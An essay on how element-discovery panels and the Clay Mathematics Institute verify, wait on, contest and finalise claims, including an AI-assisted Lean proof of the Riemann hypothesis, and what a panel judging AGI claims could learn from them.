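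The check repeats only the verification, however. If the company also claims that its system found the proof without human help, the evidence for that is in the logs. No one can repeat the discovery itself, because once a proof is public, a later model may have learned it in training. Physicists, by contrast, can make another atom of element 113 under the same conditions as the first. A panel that wanted to repeat the achievement would have to choose an unsolved problem of similar difficulty, and difficulty is hard to judge before a problem is solved.

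Outsiders can also rerun a test on a released model if the company keeps the same version available. They need enough runs to see how much the results vary and enough money to pay for as much computing as the original test used. They also need fresh questions. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can record every question, so a secret set is safe only until it is first used.

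Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can't repeat its tests. They have only the logs, which let them check the scoring but not test the system on other questions. Companies replace their models so often that they might withdraw one while a panel is still deliberating. A panel could require the company to keep the model and its harness in working order until the verdict is final, including any period for objections. This would cost very little compared with training the model.

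Under the chemists' rule, a panel should rarely waive repetition for an AGI claim. Rerunning a set of tests would usually take days or weeks, so the burden is seldom unreasonable. Tests for AGI are also unfamiliar methods, because no panel has used one to reach a verdict that later proved right. The rerun should preferably follow the 1991 group's advice to use a different laboratory and a different technique. For AI, that would mean an outside team with new questions and, where the claim allows it, a harness that the company didn't build.

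## Waiting periods and acceptance by the field

A computer can recheck a Lean proof in hours, but the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in a journal before awarding a prize. The only prize it has awarded came more than seven years after the solution was first announced. Whether such delays make sense for machine-checked proofs or claims about AI systems depends on their purpose.

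### From publication to prize

Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's 2018 rules, a solution must first appear in a "Qualifying Outlet", normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. The outlet needs a named editorial board that people can contact, and an editor who knows the field well enough to pick a suitable referee. It must publish its refereeing process, which must ensure that experts in the problem verify the paper. It must also be on the MathSciNet list (MathSciNet is a database of mathematical literature). The institute has no list of journals that qualify and won't tell authors whether a particular one does.

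However, the institute may relax or drop any of these conditions if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is likely to be correct.

The two-year waiting period starts when a proof is published, not when it is announced. Refereeing a long paper can easily take a year, so the wait after an announcement is usually longer than two years. During the waiting period, the solution has to withstand "rigorous examination" by mathematicians around the world, and the institute decides what counts as rigorous. If nobody read the paper in that time, the wait presumably wouldn't be enough.

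The solution must also achieve general acceptance. To judge this, the institute may look at independent articles and books about the solution, conferences that discuss it, awards that recognise it and any other sign of consensus. It sets no minimum for any of these, and it considers quality as well as number. Quality matters because most of these show attention as much as agreement, and a famous proof with a suspected gap would also attract many articles and conferences. An award is better evidence because another committee has had to endorse the solution, though committees may also follow one another's decisions.

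The institute can only then begin its own review and appoint its special committee, which must report "within a reasonable time". The procedure therefore has a minimum length but no maximum. If the institute refuses a prize, it may reconsider in light of new information, but only after another two years.

### Why the institute waits

The most obvious reason is that proofs of famous problems are often wrong. Henri Poincaré and a series of other outstanding mathematicians failed to prove the Poincaré conjecture. Each of their proofs had a flaw, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute. A journal usually relies on a few referees, who can miss a subtle gap in a long argument. Over two years, many more people will try to use the proof, teach it or extend it, and one of them is likely to run into any gap.

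Experts also need time to understand a proof, and traditionally they had to understand it to check it properly. A specialist reading a difficult argument has to reconstruct the steps the author left out. Until several people have done this independently, others have little reason to rely on the proof.

Waiting also means the institute doesn't have to lead opinion. An early million-dollar prize from a well-known institute could help create the acceptance that the institute is supposed to observe. This is probably why its rules forbid anyone affiliated with it from accepting requests to recognise a solution's status.

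The delay does the institute very little harm. The problems have no deadline, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems*, and the prize is a million dollars whenever it is awarded. The delay mostly affects solvers, some of whom may die before they are paid. In that case, the rules let the institute pay their heirs.

### Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture

You can pull any loop of string on the surface of a ball in to a single point without lifting it off the surface. On a doughnut, a loop that goes through the hole gets stuck. Poincaré asked in 1904 whether this test for a sphere also works one dimension up. If every loop in a finite three-dimensional shape without an edge can shrink to a point, is the shape always a three-dimensional sphere, perhaps stretched or dented?

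In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced the method that eventually answered the question. It uses an equation called the Ricci flow, which evens out the curvature of a shape much as heat spreads through a metal bar. If the flow always ran smoothly, it would turn any shape that passes Poincaré's test into a round sphere. But parts of the shape can pinch off or collapse during the flow, and Hamilton could not fully control these singularities.

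Grigoriy Perelman posted a solution online in a series of preprints in 2002 and 2003. He showed that only a few kinds of singularity occur, so mathematicians can cut each one out and continue the flow. He also showed that the singularities cannot come so much faster and faster that the flow stops.

According to Science News' *Million-dollar math prize awarded, but not necessarily accepted*, Perelman's brief preprints gave a sketch of the proof, and dozens of mathematicians worked for several years to fill in the details and check them. They presented the full proof in several book-length manuscripts. ScienceBlogs' *milleniumpreis fur perelman* (2010) mentions the detailed accounts by Kleiner and Lott and by Morgan and Tian, and reports that mathematicians generally accepted the proof by then. Writing out a proof in full is a demanding way to check it, because the writer cannot skip a step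 that looks plausible.

Perelman published the proof only as preprints, which no journal had refereed. The Clay Mathematics Institute nevertheless announced that the award followed its rules. An earlier version of those rules let the scientific advisory board accept another form of publication, so the board may have used that exception. It was sensible not to insist on a journal, because its referees would have read the proof much less thoroughly than other mathematicians already had.

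The institute announced the prize on 18 March 2010, and Perelman turned it down a few months later. He considered his contribution no greater than Hamilton's, according to an Associated Press report in R&D World (2010). Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that he objected to the institute's decision not to give Hamilton the award.

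After more than seven years, the field had established that the proof was correct, but its author still disagreed with how the credit was assigned. Waiting longer probably wouldn't have helped, because everyone could already read both men's papers and the disagreement was about how much credit the inventor of a method deserves when someone else completes the proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the infinite sum

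ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which is easy to show. The hypothesis is that all the remaining zeros have a real part of ½.

These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never off by much more than √x, so about the first half of its digits are correct.

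Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had also worked on the Euler equations, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers a generalised version for a family of related functions. By his account, he proposed the initial strategy, and the collaboration took about six weeks.

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports his explanation that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. Alpöge himself had not yet mastered much of the mathematics the proof uses.

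The proof is correct. The people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified it the next day, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains the four things they checked:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
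- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib, since a file could otherwise redefine a key term and prove something trivial.
- The proof doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

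Mathematicians immediately began making the argument shorter and more readable. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) collected the checks and posted a draft guide to the proof. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, rewrote the Lean code. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Holtz (2026) then built on this work to give a short derivation.

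| Date in 2026 | Account | Size | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge's Lean proof | About 17 million lines in 175,187 files | Yes |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide, second version | 265 pages | No, it relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't fully prove |
| 25 November | Sernau's Lean proof, readable edition | About 300,000 lines | Yes |
| 25 November | Sernau's Lean proof, compact edition | About 76,000 lines | Yes |
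| 2 December | Holtz's derivation | Short | No, it leaves one arithmetic bound to be derived |

The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original and proves the same theorems. Six checkers accepted it after five hours. But all three complete versions are computer code, and both accounts written for people have gaps. In early December, mathematicians therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true but had no full explanation of why.

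### What two years would add to a machine-checked proof

In a statement of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute accepted that a proof had been "found and formally verified". It wrote that the principles behind its rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It said that the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous and that an unhurried evaluation was still valuable.

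The word "required" goes further than the 2018 rules, which call for general acceptance but do not mention understanding. Until now, proofs that were generally accepted have mostly been understood too, but this one may be an exception. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose article Torres summarises, expected mathematicians to accept the proof once its code had been verified, before anyone understood it. Such acceptance might be enough under the wording of the rules alone, but under the December statement the institute would have to wait for an explanation.

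The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has not committed it to either reading. He said that the rules come from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

The argument for a shorter wait is that the main danger was an error in the proof, and a computer has now ruled that out more reliably than human readers could. Even with two more years, additional specialists would be very unlikely to show that the theorem is false. Other possibilities remain, such as a mistake in the formal statement or in all the checkers at once, but they are remote, and people have already looked for them.

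Even when a proof has no formal version, an examination that once took years can now start producing objections on the day the proof is posted. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. These reports don't prove that the draft is beyond repair.

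However, a Lean check covers only the Lean proof, and a journal would normally publish a written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose paper Torres also summarises, argue that the two can fail to correspond when an AI model translates an argument into Lean, as they say happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The Lean version still proves the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct. Someone still has to check a written account of the Riemann proof, and all the traditional reasons for waiting apply to that account.

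The wait also gives people time to work out who deserves credit, which is difficult when hardly anyone can follow the argument. Rubinstein's guide lists the published results that the Lean proof uses, which is a useful start, but the list doesn't show which results supplied the decisive ideas and which were routine tools. The institute would also have to judge how much of the work was Alpöge's. Its rules refer to awarding a prize to a "person", which presumably excludes Claude, but they don't specify how much of a solution the person has to contribute.

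It is less clear that withholding the money encourages anyone to explain the proof. The prize goes to whoever solves the problem. Under its rules, the institute can also reward earlier work that a solution depends on, but not later work explaining it. Kleiner, Lott, Morgan and Tian did a great deal to get Perelman's proof accepted, but none received a share of the award. An institute that cares mainly about understanding might do better to pay for good explanations directly.

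The two-year wait still seems reasonable for the prize, because the delay does little harm and the credit is uncertain. But the wait would no longer be a good reason to withhold judgement on whether the theorem is true. The institute more or less makes this distinction already, by treating the proof as verified in its statement while leaving the prize open.

The two-year wait has probably not begun, because Alpöge published the code on his own website, which has no editors or referees. The institute could use its exception, since the experts who certified the code have given it about as strong an assurance of correctness as it could want. If it counted the release of the code as publication, the earliest date for a prize would be late November 2028. If it insisted on a written account in a journal, which took a year to write and another to referee, the earliest date would be around the end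 of 2030. The rules do not explicitly require the solver to write that account, so an article by someone else might start the two-year wait.

### Proofs, elements and model releases

Recognizing a new element can take as long as awarding a Clay prize. RIKEN waited about eleven years for credit for element 113, but it spent most of that time looking for a third atom. The unions reached a verdict a little over three years after the laboratory found it.

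AI companies work to a much shorter timetable. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November, according to its announcements.

| Interval | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture, first preprint to prize | November 2002 | March 2010 | 88 |
| Element 113, first report to credit | 2004 | December 2015 | About 135 |
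| Element 113, third atom to credit | August 2012 | December 2015 | 40 |
| Clay Institute's minimum wait | Publication | Two years later | 24 |
| OpenAI, o3 to GPT-5 | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 to 5.2 | June 2026 | November 2026 | 5 |

If new models keep arriving every five months, nearly five would come out during a two-year wait, and more than 17 during a wait as long as Perelman's. These comparisons are rough because two pairs of models are a small sample, a new version may be only slightly better than the last, and companies often keep an older model available for a while. But even if the typical interval were a year, a panel that followed the Clay timetable would rule on a system that most people had stopped using.

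A late ruling is as good as an early one, and probably more accurate, if the question is who built the first AGI or in which year. But when a contract or law depends on whether AGI exists, people need an answer while the system is still in use. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, two more years of revenue share payments would have cost OpenAI nearly five months' revenue, even if the panel had agreed with it in the end.

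A long wait would also achieve less for an AI system than for a proof. Perelman's preprints didn't change while people studied them, and interest in them grew as the full accounts appeared. An AI system probably gets most of its scrutiny in its first months, when researchers compare it with its rivals and customers try it on real work. Most of these people turn to its successor once that comes out. Although a panel can make the company preserve the old model, it has no way to keep the rest of the field interested in it.

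So an AGI panel should probably judge whether a claim has been examined enough by what people have done to test it, as well as by how much time has passed. It could require a certain number of independent reruns, a period in which outsiders can use the system on their own tasks, and a public answer from the company to every serious failure they report. It could also set a short minimum period, perhaps three months, so that nobody rushes these steps. Three months is a guess, but it is shorter than either of the two intervals between models.

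Some abilities take longer to test, however. If a company claims that its system can run a small business, a few weeks of good results are weak evidence, because bad decisions about staff or debt can take a year to show. The panel would have to wait for the longer-term results or leave them out of its verdict.

General acceptance is harder for an AGI panel to adopt as a test. Mathematicians had agreed for a century on what would count as a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, so they only had to agree on whether Perelman had found one. AI researchers disagree about what AGI is, and some would reject any system that met somebody else's definition. A panel that waited for all of them to agree might never reach a decision. It could reasonably settle for most researchers agreeing that the system meets the panel's definition as written, including some who dislike that definition.

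### A provisional status

A panel could give a provisional answer in the meantime, much as the unions' experts did in 2011 when they called RIKEN's evidence for element 113 promising but insufficient. The Clay Institute's statement on the Riemann hypothesis has a similar effect.

For an AGI claim, the panel might grant provisional status once an outside team has repeated the main tests with new questions. The certificate would give the date, name the exact version of the model and its harness, and list what remained to be examined. Provisional status would lapse after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless the panel confirmed the claim. Without an expiry date, a company could keep that status indefinitely and avoid the harder examination.

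The panel would need a way to let a new version take the old one's place in the process. Starting again every five months would be wasteful, but an update can improve one ability and damage another, so it would be risky to assume that newer is always better. The panel could run a smaller set of tests on the new version, covering the abilities where the old version only just passed. If the new version did at least as well, the examination could continue with it. Otherwise, the panel would go on judging the old version.

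A third party could have held the disputed payments from the day provisional status began and released them to one company or the other after the final verdict. Neither side would have lost much by waiting. OpenAI would have had less reason to press for a quick decision, and Microsoft less reason to delay it.

Precautions are different because they may be needed most in the first few months. If a government or company has promised extra security or outside supervision for an AGI, it makes little sense to delay these until the field reaches a consensus. A mistaken precaution wastes some money and time, but people can reverse it when the provisional status lapses. If a precaution begins two years late, the system may already have been copied, sold or replaced by a more capable one. The panel could therefore let safety obligations begin with provisional status, but delay payments and the right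 to advertise an AGI until the final verdict.

Publicity would be the hardest part to control. Newspapers and investors would be tempted to drop the word "provisional", just as headlines about o3 gave only the higher of its two scores. The panel could revoke a company's provisional status if the company left the word out of its own publicity, but it couldn't penalize anyone else for doing so.

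## Verdicts, objections and reversals

The scientific unions that recognise new elements issue provisional verdicts. Anyone can object before a verdict becomes final, and the unions can reopen a case years later. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules include no comment period and provide for reopening a case only after a refusal.

### From draft to final verdict

Hofmann and colleagues set out the procedure the unions adopted in 2017. The Joint Working Party sends its draft report to both presidents, and two to four referees review it. The revised report, the referees' comments and all the correspondence then go to the journal *Pure and Applied Chemistry*. If both presidents approve the report, the journal publishes it as a provisional report and the unions announce the result together.

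Anyone may then comment for five months. The presidents and referees receive the comments, and the journal publishes at least a summary. The presidents then either make the report final or decide what else to do. Hofmann and colleagues treat silence, especially from a laboratory involved in the claim, as agreement. This is fair to a laboratory that knows the deadline and has strong reason to object, and it makes it harder for a loser to complain years later about something it could have raised at the time.

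If the panel hasn't settled a claim within two years, the presidents discuss whether it should continue and in what form, but nothing forces a decision. Earlier panels collected claims up to a cut-off date and could then take several years. A laboratory might learn only at the end that its data were insufficient, after losing time it could have spent on better experiments. Hofmann and colleagues therefore want laboratories to submit a claim as soon as a journal has accepted it, so that even a refusal comes quickly.

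The procedure has two weaknesses. The presidents who appoint the panel and approve its report also rule on the objections, so nobody independent hears an appeal. The unions also announce the discovery before the comment period starts, so retracting the announcement later would be embarrassing. It is unclear how much either weakness matters in practice, because no claim to an element seems to have gone through the new procedure yet.

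The unions may reopen even a final verdict by appointing a new panel, at any time, if someone publishes results that call it into question. If the credit moves to another laboratory, the element still keeps its name. A group working in Stockholm claimed element 102 in 1957. Researchers at Dubna later showed that the claim was wrong and made the element themselves, but chemists kept the Stockholm group's name, nobelium. Correcting the credit causes little disruption, whereas a new name would confuse people who had learned the old one.

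### A useful "not yet"

A panel that can only accept or reject has to treat good but incomplete evidence like bad evidence. Karol, Nakahara and colleagues (2003) avoided this in their panel's report, *On the claims for discovery of elements 110, 111, 112, 114, 116, and 118*. The panel had already judged some of these claims in 2001.

GSI in Darmstadt had reported three atoms of element 111 from experiments in December 1994. Their decay chains agreed with one another at two points, but both were nuclei that nobody had seen before. Only one chain clearly matched a known nucleus, dubnium-260. In 2001 the panel praised the data but asked for confirmation. GSI then made three more atoms. Three of the six chains now passed through dubnium-260 and the next known nucleus, lawrencium-256, and in 2003 the panel accepted the claim. It credited GSI's original 1995 paper, so the laboratory kept its priority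 despite the wait.

The evidence for element 112 was still too thin. GSI had two usable chains, both incomplete. One included a nucleus of rutherfordium-261 that lasted 4.7 seconds, although the isotope's known lifetime was 78 seconds. For elements 114 and 116, the panel called Dubna's experiments careful and of high quality, but the chains didn't reach any known nucleus. The panel told Dubna that a secure link to known nuclei would help, as would a direct signature of the element, such as clear X-ray energies.

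| Element | 2001 | 2003 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | Accepted | Reaffirmed | |
| 111 | Not yet | Accepted | |
| 112 | Not yet | Not yet | Accepted in 2009 |
| 114 | | Not yet | Accepted in 2011 |
| 116 | | Not yet | Accepted in 2011 |
| 118 | | Claim withdrawn by Berkeley | Credited to another team in 2015 |

The panel reaffirmed element 110 even though GSI could no longer find one of its four decay chains in the original data, because the other three were enough. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence than a verdict needs.

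The panel also distinguished between claims it rejected and claims that still needed confirmation. Another group had claimed element 112 on the basis of several effects unknown to physics, and called its evidence "impossible to refute". The panel was unconvinced. It described the evidence for 112, 114 and 116 from GSI and Dubna as "very encouraging but presently unconfirmed", and stressed that it was not calling these results invalid. GSI later won credit for 112, and *Discovery of the elements with atomic numbers greater than or equal to 113* (2011) credited 114 and 116 to Dubna and its American partners at Livermore.

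An AGI panel could use the same verdict if it gave an equally specific reason. With a verdict such as "Not yet, because the system failed to learn a new job over several weeks", a company would know what to work on and the public would have a fair idea of what the system can't do.

### How the laboratories answered in 1993

The unions' first working group, which had harder cases, divided the credit for elements 103, 104 and 105 between Berkeley and Dubna. The unions invited all three laboratories to respond and printed their answers unedited in *Responses on 'Discovery of the transfermium elements'* (Ghiorso, Seaborg and colleagues, 1993).

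Albert Ghiorso and Glenn Seaborg, who replied for Berkeley, called the group's report "riddled with errors of omission and commission". They complained that only two of the group's nine members represented the chemists' union. They also found it outrageous that the group had re-examined element 101, which Berkeley had discovered nearly forty years earlier.

Ghiorso and Seaborg's most serious objection concerned element 104. In 1964 Dubna had reported a nucleus of this element that split with a half-life of 0.3 seconds. It later changed the figure to 0.1 seconds, then 80 milliseconds and finally, in 1985, 28 milliseconds. Ghiorso and Seaborg concluded that the activity Dubna first reported had never existed. The working group had based Dubna's share of the credit on separate chemistry experiments. To interpret these, it had used an unpublished document, its own statistical analysis and calculations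 that one of its members had made with a Dubna scientist. Ghiorso and Seaborg thought it unfair to credit Dubna with conclusions its scientists had not drawn at the time.

Greenwood, a member of the group, later explained how the chemistry identified element 104. Scientists at Dubna turned the new atoms into a chloride within a fraction of a second and sent the gas through a hot quartz tube four metres long. Element 104 should form a chloride that stays a gas under these conditions. No lighter element that splits spontaneously forms such a chloride, and the nuclear reaction couldn't have produced a heavier element. Atoms that passed through the tube and then split therefore had to be element 104, whatever their half-life.

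This is a good reason to give Dubna some credit, since it had claimed the right element and its chemical evidence supported the claim. But a panel that helps one claimant reinterpret old data should offer the others the same help, and Ghiorso and Seaborg said Berkeley never had that chance.

Dubna thought the group had undervalued some of its papers, but wrote that agreeing to cooperate obliged it to respect the decision. Darmstadt also accepted the report, although it believed it alone had discovered element 108.

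The working group had already disbanded, so its nine former members replied as individuals. They pointed out that they had sent the laboratories a list of publications early on and asked for anything missing. They declined to answer Berkeley's scientific criticisms point by point. They thanked Berkeley for finding six misprints but conceded nothing else, and they changed none of their conclusions.

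This worked poorly as an appeal because the judges were reviewing their own work and did not answer the detailed argument about element 104. Publishing the whole exchange was more useful, because readers could see exactly what Berkeley disputed and that the other two laboratories accepted the result despite some reservations.

### The fight over names

Discoverers traditionally propose an element's name, so sharing the credit for elements 104 and 105 gave two rival laboratories, Berkeley and Dubna, a claim to name them. These two did not agree on names, although Darmstadt and Dubna did. According to Greenwood, scientists in different countries were using different names for the same elements.

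In August 1994, a commission of twenty chemists tried to settle the names of the transfermium elements. According to IUPAC's *Names and symbols of transfermium elements* (1994), the commission voted 16 to 4 against naming an element after a living person. This ruled out seaborgium, Berkeley's choice for element 106, because Seaborg was still alive. Nobody disputed that Berkeley and its partners at Livermore had discovered it. IUPAC's leadership accepted the commission's list as definitive, subject to a vote by IUPAC's council the following year.

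| Element | Name in 1994 | Name in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | Dubnium | Rutherfordium |
| 105 | Joliotium | Dubnium |
| 106 | Rutherfordium | Seaborgium |
| 107 | Bohrium | Bohrium |
| 108 | Hahnium | Hassium |
| 109 | Meitnerium | Meitnerium |

The list drew objections, particularly from the United States and Germany. IUPAC's *Names And Symbols Of Transfermium Elements* (1997) acknowledges that people criticised both the names and the way the union had handled them. In September 1995 the union made the list provisional after all and asked for comments, most of which came from nuclear scientists. The commission then dropped its rule about living people, which many chemists considered irrelevant, and drew up a new list. The council approved it on 30 August 1997 by 64 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions (IUPAC, 1997).

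At least 18 of the 20 commissioners had voted for every name on the 1994 list, so near-unanimity on a panel is weak evidence that outsiders will accept its decision. IUPAC's recommendations have no legal force, so the new names would have been useless if chemists had refused to use them.

The commission kept the working group's findings about who discovered what, but compromised on the names. This was sensible, because compromising on a name doesn't make it false. The commission named an element after Dubna partly because the laboratory there had developed methods that others relied on, and partly because several names already honoured Berkeley. An AGI panel could likewise compromise on the title or wording of a certificate, but not on whether a system had passed its tests.

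### The dispute over elements 115 and 117

IUPAC announced the discovery of elements 113, 115, 117 and 118 on 30 December 2015. According to Scientific American, the head of IUPAC's inorganic chemistry division approved the panel's findings in under an hour, after noting that referees had reviewed them. The union wanted to avoid leaks, and the laboratories were eager for the news.

The evidence for elements 115 and 117 relied partly on comparing two experiments. Dubna had made element 117, which decays into element 115, and had also made element 115 directly. None of the decay chains reached a known nucleus. But if both experiments had produced the same element 115 nucleus, the decays that followed should match, and each experiment would support the other.

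Physicists at Lund University in Sweden and their German colleagues disputed the match. *A new assessment of the alleged link between element 115 and element 117 decay chains* (Forsberg, Rudolph and colleagues, 2016) compared ten chains from element 117 with four short chains that Dubna had obtained by making element 115 directly. One of the four had much longer decay times than the others. The table gives the average half-lives in seconds.

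| Decaying nucleus | Ten chains from element 117 | Four chains from element 115 | The same without the unusual chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element 115 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Element 113 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Element 111 | 21 | 11 | 1.1 |

The uncertainties are large with so few decays, and the first two columns are roughly compatible. But the agreement depends on a single chain. Laboratories in Berkeley and Darmstadt had since recorded ten more short chains of element 115, and all ten resembled the three ordinary ones.

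Forsberg and colleagues then simulated sets of chains in which each type of nucleus had just one half-life, and checked whether the real decay times varied by a similar amount. Their method extends Schmidt's earlier test of decay times. They rejected a common origin for the fourteen Dubna chains with nearly 100 percent confidence, and still with more than 99 percent confidence when they left out the unusual chain. They questioned only the interpretation of Dubna's measurements.

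The Lund physicists weren't opposed to the new elements. In 2013 Lund University had announced evidence for element 115, including photons with energies close to those expected of its X-rays. Claes Fahlander, one of the group, told Scientific American that he expected later experiments to confirm both elements but considered the verdict "premature".

Many colleagues seem to have agreed. At a meeting in Sweden in May 2016, someone asked for a show of hands on whether to announce the names as planned. Walter Loveland, a nuclear chemist who was there, said most people voted to delay and some of the Russian scientists walked out. David Hinde, an Australian physicist, asked the 50 or so researchers whether the panel's findings were scientifically satisfactory, and very few said yes. The unions announced the names in June anyway. Bruce McKellar, then president of the physicists' union, had doubts,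 but most of the people he consulted thought the overall conclusions were probably sound.

Robert Barber, a member of the panel, defended the verdict by saying that no other type of evidence was available. Loveland supported the decision overall and doubted that anyone would reverse it. Vladimir Utyonkov of Dubna thought little of the panel but was confident in his laboratory's claim. In 2017 he and a colleague published a critique of the Lund group's statistics, which Forsberg and Leino (2019) rejected in *Comment on 'Analysis of decay chains of superheavy nuclei'*.

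Barber's reply is the least convincing, because a lack of alternatives doesn't make weak evidence stronger. The panel could have said "not yet", as the 2003 panel did when Dubna's chains for elements 114 and 116 ended too early.

Since then, a GSI team has recorded chains from element 117, and *Decay spectroscopy of heavy and superheavy nuclei* (2025) reports that two of them agree with two of Dubna's sixteen for the same isotope. Dubna has added ten chains of the disputed isotope of element 115, according to *First experiment at the Super Heavy Element Factory*. In *Results and plans for nuclear spectroscopy of superheavy nuclei* (2022), Rudolph, one of the original critics, suggested other ways the chains of the two elements might be linked. The verdict still stands, and it may well be right even if the panel relied on a faulty argument.

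The argument still matters, because later claimants can cite a method that a panel has accepted. If an AGI panel certified a system partly because of a misleading test, the next company would have good reason to rely on that test too. A panel should therefore be willing to correct its reasons even when it keeps its verdict.

Under the 2017 rules, the comment period would have lasted until the end of May 2016. The Swedish meeting took place that month, and Forsberg and colleagues submitted their paper on 18 May, so the unions could have received both objections before making the verdict final. The presidents might still have approved it, but only after considering the criticism.

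### Finality at the Clay Institute

The Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't give reasons for its decisions, so a mathematician who doesn't get a prize can't easily tell what to fix. The decisions are final, except that the institute may reconsider a refusal, but only two years after new information comes to light.

This exception covers only refusals. The rules include no procedure for taking back a prize if someone later finds a fatal error or an earlier author. The institute has to get a positive decision right the first time, which helps explain why it takes so long. The unions can decide on less evidence because they can reassign the credit for an element.

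Making decisions final helps a small foundation by deterring endless appeals from people with a million dollars at stake, and the two-year bar gives mathematicians time to examine the new information. A refused author can still publish, and others can still use the proof.

If a two-year bar applied to an AI company, it would block claims about several later and probably better models. If it applied only to the rejected system, the company could avoid it by submitting a new version. An AGI panel could instead let companies submit new systems at any time, at their own expense, and limit appeals about old ones to factual errors, breaches of procedure and new evidence. People who hadn't sat on the original panel should hear those appeals. Outsiders should have the same right to appeal against a positive verdict, since the company wouldn't.

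### Verdicts in degrees

Astrobiologists face a similar problem when they report possible signs of life. A signal is rarely conclusive, but the public tends to hear either that scientists have found life or that they haven't. James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and colleagues proposed a seven-level scale in *Call for a framework for reporting evidence for life beyond Earth* (2021).

| Level | What researchers have done |
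|---|---|
| 1 | Detected a signal that life is known to produce |
| 2 | Ruled out contamination |
| 3 | Shown or predicted that life could produce the signal in that environment |
| 4 | Shown that all known non-biological sources are implausible there |
| 5 | Detected a second, independent sign of life |
| 6 | Ruled out other explanations that people proposed after the announcement |
| 7 | Observed further behaviour that they had predicted life would show there |

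Methane on Mars, for example, could come from microbes or from reactions between water and rock, so a detection alone would reach only level 1. Showing that the spacecraft hadn't brought the gas from Earth would raise the detection to level 2.

Much of this would work for AGI. A high score would put a claim at level 1, and ruling out leaked questions and hidden human help would raise it to level 2. At higher levels, the panel would have to exclude narrower explanations, such as a harness that was responsible for most of the score, and then find the same ability with a different kind of test. Level 6 is particularly useful because a claim can't reach it until critics have had time to respond.

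The levels aren't probabilities, however, and a very surprising claim at level 4 may still be less likely to be true than an ordinary one at level 2. Evidence can also arrive in a different order from the levels, and a company could advertise "level 1" as though it were an achievement. A panel would need to publish its reasons along with the level, as the element panels do in their discovery profiles.

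### How much proof to demand

A grade describes the evidence, but someone still has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to act on. That depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, C₁ the loss from a false declaration, and C₂ the loss from a missed one. Assume a correct decision causes no loss.

If the panel declares that the milestone has been reached, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C₁. If it doesn't, the expected cost is pC₂. Declaring is better when

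(1 − p)C₁ < pC₂, which means p > C₁/(C₁ + C₂).

Suppose a false declaration is nine times as harmful as a missed one. The threshold is then 9/(9 + 1), so the panel should declare only if it is more than 90 percent sure. If instead a missed declaration is nine times as harmful as a false one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Given the same evidence, a panel that is 60 percent sure should refuse in the first case and declare in the second.

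The formula also shows when "not yet" is the best answer. In the first case, with losses of 9 and 1, if the panel is 80 percent sure that the milestone has been reached, declaring has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and refusing has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If a further test would settle the question at a loss of 0.3, including the delay, the panel should run the test first, because 0.3 is lower than both.

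Real panels can't calculate this precisely. The unions' first working group couldn't put a number on its certainty even for elements, where the physics is well understood, and a probability of AGI would be much rougher. People also disagree about how bad each mistake would be. But to use the formula, panel members have to state which mistake they fear more, and they can often do that without agreeing on p.

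### One verdict, several uses

The threshold for naming an element should be high. A mistake stays in the periodic table, since the unions won't rename an element, while a delay does the discoverers little harm if they keep their priority, as GSI did with element 111. The Clay Institute has even more reason for caution, because it has no procedure for recovering a million-dollar prize and the solver of a problem can usually wait.

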